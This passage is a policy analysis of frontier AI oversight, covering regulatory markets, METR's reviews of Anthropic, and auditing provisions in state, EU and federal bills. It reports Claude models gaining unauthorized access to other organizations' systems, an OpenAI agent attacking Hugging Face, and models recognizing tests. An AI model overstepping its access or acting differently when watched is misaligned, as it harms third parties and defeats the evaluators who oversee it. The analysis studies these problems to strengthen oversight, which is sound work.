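Ball drew heavily on "regulatory markets", an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic and restates in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026). Companies would have to hire a licensed private regulator, and government would decide what these regulators must achieve. For example, government might require that a model not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than existing tools do. The regulators would then work out which tests and safeguards achieve this, and compete for clients on cost and quality.

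The closest American precedent is FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA has a monopoly, but Hadfield wants several competing regulators. Government could then more credibly threaten to close a bad one, because its clients could still operate.

Hadfield admits that private regulators would want to please their clients, but points out that a regulator would lose all of those clients if government found that it had failed or taken bribes. Private regulators could also pay for better expertise than a public agency whose budget depends on politicians. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators, and may be less likely. But she says the whole system depends on government's ability to supervise the private regulators.

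Government would find it hard to judge regulators by their record of preventing rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator keeps each client's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 percent a year, and a lenient one lets it rise to 2 percent. If each had five clients for five years, the chance of no catastrophe would be 0.99^25, or 78 percent, for the strict regulator and 0.98^25, or 60 percent, for the lenient one. The most likely outcome is that government would see a perfect record for both.

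Regulatory markets should therefore work better for problems such as biased hiring software, where government can count the results, than for catastrophic risks. For catastrophic risks, government would need to check the private regulators' work directly, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat when they repeated auditors' readings.

### What METR has seen at Anthropic

For now, outside evaluation of frontier developers mostly depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. METR, a nonprofit that raises money from donors, does much of this work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately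 support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. So an evaluator can have some influence over a developer's safety argument without legal power.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). The report includes a review of that argument by Anthropic's own model, Claude, which hardly counts as an independent check. On October 20, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

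METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who had read only the public report would have been too reassured, and they still can't see the examples. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarized the review in a heading that said METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low, so Anthropic and its critics could each quote the part that supported them.

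By then Anthropic had agreed to give METR much wider access. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff would get company computers, office space and nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the report's headline.

The first results appeared on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and identify the important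 evidence it could not discuss.

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. Anthropic could not prevent METR from publishing that finding, which is an improvement on the October terms. The public still has to trust METR on much of the evidence. A regulator with the right to read the unredacted version could check that evidence without revealing Anthropic's secrets to rivals.

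Preparing for an outside evaluation can also expose problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

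METR's position is still weak in some ways. Anthropic chose METR, decides what to redact and can presumably end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary. The office space makes inspection easier, but it brings METR's staff into daily contact with the people they evaluate. Over time this contact could lead to the collusion that Martimort describes, although nothing suggests it has happened.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

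An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement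 about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, and the accounts are partly compatible, since a researcher whose job is to talk to METR could still tell METR more than company policy allows. But if the company alone decides what employees may share, and can dismiss them for sharing more, cautious employees will probably tell an evaluator less than they are allowed to. A law that gave evaluators access to staff could also specify what staff may tell them and forbid retaliation for it. The same law could protect developers by requiring evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential.

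### Does licensing evaluators create another office to capture?

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants audits of frontier developers to become routine. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety claims, and that they examine whole companies as well as single models. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's October review, which relied on one document, would be near the bottom of that scale. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of statements from Lori Trahan's office, AVERI called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far but asked its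 sponsors to clarify some auditing provisions.

That bill and its predecessor would have the government license auditors. The Cato Institute objects that licensing carries the usual danger of regulatory capture. This concern is reasonable, because the licensing office could approve an auditor because developers like it, or reject new auditors to protect existing ones from competition.

Gujarat gives the objection some support, since the state had certified all the auditors and certification alone evidently did not make them honest. But it also suggests that the law could make the licensing office less worth capturing by publishing the qualifications in advance and requiring the office to license everyone who meets them. A public lottery could then match evaluators with developers. With three licensed evaluators, a developer that had corruptly obtained a license for a lenient one would get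 that evaluator only about one year in three. A licensing official would then have much less to sell than one who could approve or delay a model worth $10 million a day.

Abolishing the license would not solve the problem either, because developers could then hire anyone willing to call a model safe. Readers would have to know the evaluators well to tell a serious audit from a worthless one.

The Cato Institute hopes outside auditors will also guard against unfounded safety claims by government, but an auditor would find it hard to contradict a government that could cancel its license at will. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, for example, an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department might have hesitated to say that the flaw was minor. The law should therefore let a licensing office cancel an evaluator's license only for reasons listed in the law, and let the evaluator appeal to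 a court.

### What may not carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and frontier AI differs from textile manufacturing in ways that matter for nearly every part of the reform.

The market for AI evaluators is much smaller. Eighteen audit firms worked in the treatment group in its first year. If each had an equal chance of drawing a given plant every year, a firm would have had about a 16 percent chance of drawing it again within three years. With three AI evaluators, the chance of drawing the same developer again would be 1 − (2/3)^3, or 70 percent. A lottery would still stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it would not stop the two from building a relationship and trading other favors, such as jobs.

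Changing evaluators often would also be expensive, because an AI evaluator may need months to understand a developer's models and monitoring systems, while a pollution auditor can measure a chimney in a day. For financial audits, where learning a client's accounts is costly, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. Longer assignments would make an evaluator better informed but closer to the developer. An evaluator that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI also takes knowledge of Anthropic's research with it, so developers will resist giving it full access.

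The repeat readings may be the hardest part to copy. Auditors and engineering colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so a large difference usually meant that somebody had cheated. Hadfield points out that there is no established science for measuring an AI model's risks. Even with access to the same confidential evidence, METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If nobody knows the right answer, a bonus for accuracy makes little sense and might reward evaluators just for agreeing with one another.

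Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The Gujarat plants knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day, but the colleges' surprise visits could catch them. It is harder to surprise a model that can infer from its instructions that it is being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

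A second evaluator could still check the factual parts of an assessment, such as whether the first evaluator ran the tests it described, whether the developer handed over all the relevant transcripts, and whether a safeguard was operating on the date given in the report. CAISI might do this, if it could hire enough people with the right skills. But it is part of the Commerce Department, so it would be a better check on developers than on the government.

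The common fund is easier to copy because it doesn't require anyone to agree on how to measure risk. If a thorough evaluation cost $10 million, five developers could cover a year's evaluations with $50 million. Anthropic's share would be less than an hour and a half of its revenue at the August 2026 rate. The fund would need a fixed formula for collecting and spending the money, because an official who could cut an evaluator's budget after a critical report would have much the same power over the evaluator as a paying client.

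## Which safeguards are in state and European AI laws?

Legislatures have adopted the proposed safeguards unevenly. All seven texts in the table below make companies disclose something, but only Utah's act expires as a whole. New York's RAISE Act appears twice because the governor signed one text in December 2025 and its replacement three months later.

| Measure | Sunset | Scheduled government review | What officials can do | Disclosure | Approval before release | Outside audits |
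|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | None | Computing thresholds and audit rules updated yearly from 2027 | Write rules with a board's approval; ask a court to stop a release | Safety protocol, audit report, incidents | None, but a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yearly |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None | Yearly advice on definitions from 2027 | Seek fines; accept equivalent federal incident rules | Safety framework, model reports, incidents | None | None |
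| RAISE as passed and signed, 2025 | None | None | Sue developers | Safety protocol, incidents | None, but a ban on unreasonably risky releases | None |
| RAISE as amended, 2026 | None | Yearly report with suggested changes from 2028 | Write rules; add reporting duties; seek fines | As in SB 53, plus an ownership filing | None, but developers must file first | None |
| Illinois SB 315, awaiting signature in June 2026 | None reported | None reported | Seek fines | As in SB 53, plus an ownership filing | None reported | Required |
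| Utah AI Policy Act, 2024 | July 1, 2027 (originally May 1, 2025) | Yearly report to legislators | Relax rules for individual companies | Notice to consumers that they are dealing with AI | None | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Only for the power to amend technical details | Yearly for some lists; wider evaluations from 2028 | Demand information; test, restrict or recall models; fine | Technical documentation, incidents | None for general-purpose models | Only in a voluntary code, with exceptions |

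### What did California drop after the veto?

SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a state agency would have issued new regulations every year, starting in 2027, on which models the law covered and how auditors should work. The board would have had to approve them before they took effect. The bill had included a state body to oversee developers since at least March 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

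The independence rules in the California Legislature's *SB 1047* protected the board from companies better than from politicians. Members could not take instructions from anybody, have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, or serve for more than eight years in a row. But whoever appointed a member could dismiss them at will, and the governor appointed five of the nine. A governor who disliked a proposed threshold could have dismissed a majority of the board.

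The bill's mandate was also broader than SB 53's. The bill's list of critical harms ended with a clause, absent from SB 53, that covered other grave harms to public safety "of comparable severity" to those listed. That clause would have covered unforeseen dangers, but it would also have given officials room to stretch the law.

SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require them to get permission before release. The Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce the prohibition. A violation that hurt somebody or created an imminent threat could have cost the developer 10 percent of what it spent on computing to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. On a $100 million training run, that is $10 million or $30 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

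Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The auditor could have read unredacted documents, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the audit report. But the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. The state could have fined auditors who recklessly or deliberately broke the rules, and the yearly audit regulations were supposed to protect auditors' independence. We cannot know whether those regulations would have required random assignment or a common fund.

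The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes long passages from Newsom's veto message. In them, he complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a "false sense of security", and that it ignored whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a law that could adapt to the technology. He did not object to the board or the audits in these passages.

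SB 53 nonetheless dropped the board, the ban on risky releases, the duty to be able to shut a model down completely, and the requirement that cloud companies check customers buying enough computing power to train a large model. A July 2025 version restored mandatory audits, starting in 2030, but the September amendments removed them and several other provisions "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Large developers now have to disclose only how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, and a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

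A less noticed omission from SB 53 may matter as much. SB 1047 required a developer to write its safety protocol objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. SB 53 instead requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of ten subjects. The older wording might have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI defended itself partly by calling its own framework ambiguous.

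SB 53 gives state officials few powers they could use to do favors for companies. Under the text in AGORA, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The Office's only rulemaking power is to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict. The law also stops cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. These limits would probably appeal to R Street and worry Wei's interviewees.

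### Why are there two RAISE Acts?

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York had already passed a stricter bill, but it later adopted much of California's text.

An early version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, required yearly outside audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The audits met fierce opposition, and neither they nor the employee protections survived, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules. The bill that passed in June 2025 still prohibited developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New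 York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December on the understanding that legislators would change it. She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the compromise, in which California's language replaced much of the bill but several of New York's provisions remained. Hochul said she wanted changes because the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

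New York seems to have had a ban on unreasonably risky releases for about a week in March 2026. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) gives the date of enactment as December 19, 2025, which puts the start at about March 19, 2026. Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, which removed the ban and postponed everything else to January 1, 2027.

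The amended act borrows heavily from SB 53 but gives officials considerably more power. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office can write rules to carry out the act and can consider requiring developers to report or publish more. According to DWT, no California agency has comparable authority. If Thierer and Chilson are right that agencies tend to expand, this should happen first at New York's office.

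A large developer also can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement is a bit like a license, except that the act gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete filing, so officials can't sell approvals. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue. Developers must renew their filings every two years, but the office's own powers have no end date.

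Making developers pay for the office has mixed effects on capture. The department calculates each company's share, so a developer can't punish the office for a critical finding by withholding money. But legislators may watch the office less closely because it costs taxpayers nothing.

New York also requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York's amended act has no whistleblower protections of its own, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. It prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the employees best placed to expose them would have to rely on the state's general employment law for protection.

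### Illinois kept the audits

Illinois SB 315 resembles the other two states' laws but also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. The legislature had passed the bill, and it was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). It includes whistleblower protections, an ownership filing like New York's, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, while CSIS gives it as 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent threats to life. Neither source mentions an expiry date or a scheduled review.

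SB 315 has no system for licensing auditors. If developers can also choose their auditors, as they could have under SB 1047, Illinois will rely mostly on auditors' reputations, an approach that did not work well for credit ratings.

Four of these state bills reached a governor. All four had included audits at some stage, but only SB 1047 and SB 315 still did in their final versions, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Michigan's HB 4668 would also require audits but was not close to passing when CSIS reviewed it. Virginia considered licensing independent verification organizations, then enacted a law that only requires a legislative commission to study the idea. Legislators have given up audits much more readily than disclosure, though audits have not failed everywhere.

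### What happened when Utah's law was due to expire?

Utah's AI Policy Act is a consumer law that does not address catastrophic risk. It requires some businesses to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. It also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements that temporarily relax rules or penalties for a company testing an AI product. The act took effect on May 1, 2024, and was due to expire on May 1, 2025.

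In their 2025 session, legislators extended the law by passing SB 332, which moved its expiration date to July 1, 2027. They also narrowed the disclosure duty through SB 226. Most businesses now have to disclose their use of AI only when a consumer clearly asks, but people in licensed occupations such as medicine must disclose it without being asked in high-risk conversations.

Utah renewed its law on time and also revised it, a better result than Congress managed with CISA 2015. But one case is weak evidence that the deadline caused the revision, and New York rewrote most of the RAISE Act within months without a deadline. Utah's legislators also had very little time to learn from the law, because they had to vote when the office was only about ten months old.

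The expiry date does apply to a power that should have one, because agreeing to relax the rules for a single company is the kind of favor that worried Laffont and Tirole. Companies with such agreements may lobby for the office's renewal, but at least they have to make their case to the legislature.

### The European Union relies on reviews

The AI Act gives European officials more power than any American state law gives state officials. CSIS notes that the Act's strictest duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and that the AI Office can apply them to smaller models too. These duties require developers to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission, which runs the AI Office, can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw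 a model.

The requirement for outside evaluation is weaker. The act lets developers do their own evaluations. A voluntary code of practice calls for independent ones, but a developer can skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception could apply often, because few qualified evaluators exist.

The act has no expiry date. Article 112 instead sets out a long schedule of reviews:

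- Every year, the Commission considers whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses.
- By August 2028, it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.
- By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole act and propose amendments where appropriate.

The Commission's power to amend certain technical details, including the 10^25 threshold, does have a time limit. Article 97 grants it for five years from August 1, 2024. Unlike the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can lower the threshold as well as raise it. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block any such change within three months.

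But when the five years end, the power automatically continues for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months beforehand. Unlike a power with an American sunset clause, it can't lapse because legislators are distracted, as CISA 2015 did, but its critics have to organize to end it. The Parliament and the Council can also revoke the power at any time, so the deadline mainly ensures that they receive a report on how the Commission has used it.

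### Have reviews changed any of these laws?

The biggest change to the AI Act so far is a delay that came about outside the Act's scheduled evaluations. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027, for most of these uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The delay did not postpone the duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

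This shows that European legislators can revise the act when they want to. It also makes their scheduled reviews less useful. The evaluations due in August 2028 would have drawn on two years of experience with the main high-risk rules. They will now draw on only eight months, unless they are postponed too.

It is too early to judge in the United States, because California's Department of Technology owes its first recommendations on definitions by January 1, 2027, and New York's office will not report until 2028. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) predicts that California's definitions will expand over time, although the department's instructions point toward covering fewer models. The legislature can ignore the department's advice. Pressure to revise SB 53 has already come from OpenAI, which asked for stronger rules on training and testing after its agent attacked Hugging Face.

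Who reviews an AI law may matter more than when they review it. In California, the Department of Technology does not enforce SB 53, so it gains little by recommending a broader law. New York asks the office that administers the RAISE Act to suggest changes to it, and the European Commission evaluates its own AI Office. Both have an interest in concluding that they need more authority. An outside reviewer would be more credible, and New York and the EU could appoint one without adding an expiry date to their laws.

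### Did sponsors mention capture?

The sponsors of these laws gave reasons other than capture for the features that might limit it. SB 53's findings emphasize public trust and evidence about risk. They also mention competition and avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, but not the risk that officials might come to serve the companies they supervise. In New York, Gounardes (2025) defended his bill in *The RAISE Act requires large AI developers to have a safety plan* by comparing AI safeguards to seatbelts and airbags.

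The limits on state agencies seem to have come mostly from bargaining. California removed the Attorney General's power to change SB 53's coverage, which limits officials' discretion as Buchanan would have wanted, but the same set of amendments also removed the audits, which were a check on developers. A legislature designing a law to resist capture would have had good reason to remove that power and little reason to remove the audits. SB 1047's conflict-of-interest rules were the clearest attempt to keep regulators independent of industry, and California dropped them when it dropped the board.

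## Which safeguards are in the federal bills?

In December 2024, a bipartisan group of five senators proposed letting the Commerce Department prohibit the release of dangerous AI models. The two main House proposals of 2026 rely mostly on disclosure and outside audits instead. Both come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Congress had passed none of the three by early December 2026.

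| Measure | Sunset | Scheduled government review | What officials can do | Disclosure | Approval before release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, 2024 | None | Yearly activity reports; from the third year, studies of new risks every two years | Set testing standards; prohibit a release; fine | To government only | Government review of up to 90 days | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Three years, for CAISI, disclosure, audits and preemption | Yearly from 2028, including gaps in the law | Write rules; license evaluators; refer violations to the Attorney General | Safety framework, model reports, incidents | None | Twice a year, by licensed IVOs |
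| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | None, except for emergency orders | Framework rules yearly; thresholds every two years; evaluator market yearly | Write listed rules; raise thresholds; license evaluators; suspend models in an emergency | Same, plus an ownership filing | None, but large developers must file first | Yearly audit; for the largest developers, also an IVO report at least every six months |

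### A power to prohibit releases

S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department. The office would have designed a test of whether a model made it easier to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. Anyone planning to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to run the test and submit the results. The office would have had up to 90 days to review them, and could have prohibited the release if the developer had not done enough about those risks. A developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, and either could have taken another 90 days.

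The bill limited the office to those five kinds of risk, and only Congress could have changed which models it covered. But the bill had no revenue or spending test, so a startup with one frontier model would have faced the same review as OpenAI. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's statement that new requirements should "not bar new entrants".

Ninety days are worth $900 million to a developer whose model earns $10 million a day, so anyone able to shorten a review would have had something valuable to sell. The 90 days would have begun only when the office accepted the developer's notice, so the total wait could have been longer.

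However, the text never expressly requires the developer to wait. It forbids releasing a model that the office has already prohibited, and it lets the Secretary set timelines by regulation. Without such a regulation, a developer could perhaps have submitted its results and released the model the same week. Officials would then have had less opportunity to seek favors in exchange for faster approval, but the developer could have published the model's weights before anyone finished checking it.

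S. 5616 had no expiry date, and it did not require outside audits or make developers publish anything. Congress would have received yearly statistics on the reviews and their outcomes, but only the developer and the office would have seen most of the evidence. In Laffont and Tirole's model, that makes a private deal between them easier. The bill died about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

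### What would end after three years?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June 2026, puts a three-year limit on each of four sections. These cover CAISI's legal basis, developers' disclosure duties, audits by licensed IVOs, and a ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

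The rules would have operated for less than three years. Large developers would have had a year after enactment to publish a safety framework and hire an IVO, so Congress would have seen four or five rounds of twice-yearly audits before the rules lapsed. A developer that disliked the audits might well have done the minimum and waited, as Gersen expects of companies under temporary laws.

The draft's protection for whistleblowers has no end date. It covers contractors as well as employees, and an employer that retaliated would owe double back pay. But it protects people who report violations of federal AI law, and there would be far fewer violations once the disclosure and audit duties lapsed. The draft also doesn't list IVOs among those to whom an employee can safely report a violation, which is odd because the bill depends on them.

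The Cato Institute objected that the whole system could end after three years. The compliance teams developers had built and the staff evaluators had hired might all have become unnecessary on the same day. CAISI could have continued, since the Commerce Department already runs it without such a statute, but the department could then have closed it at any time.

Each expiry would have favored different people. Ending the disclosure and audit duties would have suited developers that found them burdensome and critics who expected them to entrench incumbents. IVOs would have lost their main source of business, so they would have lobbied for renewal whether or not their audits were useful. Ending preemption would have suited states, and people who wanted stricter rules than Congress was willing to pass, but it would have hurt developers that wanted a single national rule.

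Suppose the federal duties cost a developer $20 million a year, and state laws would cost it $30 million a year if the federal law lapsed and they came back into force. Renewing the federal law then saves the developer $10 million a year, so it has a reason to support renewal. If the state laws would cost only $5 million, the developer saves $15 million a year by letting the federal law lapse. Strict state laws that would return on expiry would therefore have made the federal law more likely to be renewed.

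This works only if the sections expire or are renewed together, but the draft gave each one its own sunset clause. Congress could have renewed the ban on state laws and let the disclosure duties and audits lapse. Developers would lobby hardest for that result, and it could easily have happened in a stopgap bill, given how Congress has handled CISA 2015. A better clause would have ended preemption automatically whenever the federal duties were not in force.

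Another weakness of CAISI's section is that no government could use information a company gave CAISI to regulate that company. This restriction might encourage companies to be frank, and it makes the office less worth capturing because it has less to trade. But CAISI would also have received the IVOs' reports and referred violations to the Attorney General, which is hard to reconcile with the restriction.

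### What did the FRONTIER Act change?

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had developed from the larger draft (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The bill dropped the draft's three-year limits, and neither the full text from the U.S. House of Representatives nor the official summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan includes a general expiry date. Preemption would also be permanent, though narrower than in the draft.

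The bill would limit officials' powers but set no end date for them. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on what a safety framework must contain, how to license IVOs, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The Under Secretary could also raise the coverage thresholds, but most of the other rules the office could write concern forms and procedures.

The rule on frameworks is probably the most important. SB 53 lets developers decide most of the wording of their frameworks, whereas a federal minimum could require promises that outsiders can check. But developers would have good reason to lobby for a vague minimum, because it would apply nationwide and no state could set a stricter standard.

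The bill improves on SB 53's incident reporting rules. A developer would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary once it reasonably believed it had lost control of a model, whether or not anybody was hurt. OpenAI took nearly four weeks after finding the Medicare breach to email the Australian government. The report would have gone to the US government instead, but at least one government would have learned of the breach roughly three weeks sooner.

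It also drops two useful parts of the draft. It has no whistleblower section, and it does not require the Under Secretary to send Congress yearly advice on definitions and gaps in the law, as the draft required of CAISI's director. Critics may welcome the second omission, since an agency asked to list gaps in its own authority will usually find some. But no one else would have that job, so there would be no scheduled review of whether the act as a whole was working.

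### Audits and assessments

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an auditor each year to determine whether it had followed its own framework. The very largest developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough. A company that fully followed a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but fail the IVO's assessment.

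The developer could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. This rules out the crudest deals, but the developer would still choose the auditor. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a client and values each year's profit at 90 percent of the year before. The contracts it hopes to win in later years are worth

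$1 million × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $9 million

An auditor that writes a harsh report still receives this year's fee but may lose the $9 million. A limit of three years per client would cut the possible loss to about $1.7 million, though a similar limit did not keep auditors in Gujarat honest.

The text on IVOs doesn't repeat the ban on fees that depend on the result. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules, even though their judgments would be harder to check than an auditor's and worth more to the developer. Congress should probably extend the ban to IVOs.

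In other respects the IVO provisions are fairly strong:

- The IVO would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months.
- It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first.
- The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would then give a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate.
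- If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
- The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings.

The last of these resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to repeat any fixed share of assessments. An official on good terms with a developer could choose never to ask for a repeat.

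The standard that IVOs would apply is surprisingly loose. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the size and probability of both into account. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits of $100 billion, and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $1 trillion. Treated as a simple comparison of expected values, the standard accepts any probability of catastrophe below

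$100 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 10 percent

Few people would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe safe. The developer is also likely to supply the estimate of benefits, and doubling it would double the acceptable risk. A lenient IVO could accept an optimistic forecast and defend it as professional judgment, without hiding any evidence.

Few lawsuits against an IVO could succeed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, so a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue. Those who could sue would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting facts but sets no fine for it, although other laws against lying to the government might apply. The main penalty would be the loss of a license.

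The draft handled that penalty badly because it required the government to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, even if the IVO had warned the developer and been ignored. The FRONTIER Act adds an exception for that case, which gives an IVO a strong reason to put its warnings in writing. But the bill doesn't limit the Under Secretary to the listed grounds for revoking a license or set out an appeal process, so an IVO that contradicted the government about a risk might still worry about losing its license.

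Developers must retain an IVO only after the Under Secretary has licensed one that can take on clients, and they then have a year to comply. The Under Secretary may license an applicant only after finding every element of its plan adequate, which is hard to show in a field with no settled methods. If no applicant passed, or if an official friendly to the industry rejected them all, the strongest check in the bill would never take effect. A deadline for the first license would help, as would requiring CAISI to do the assessments until an IVO is available.

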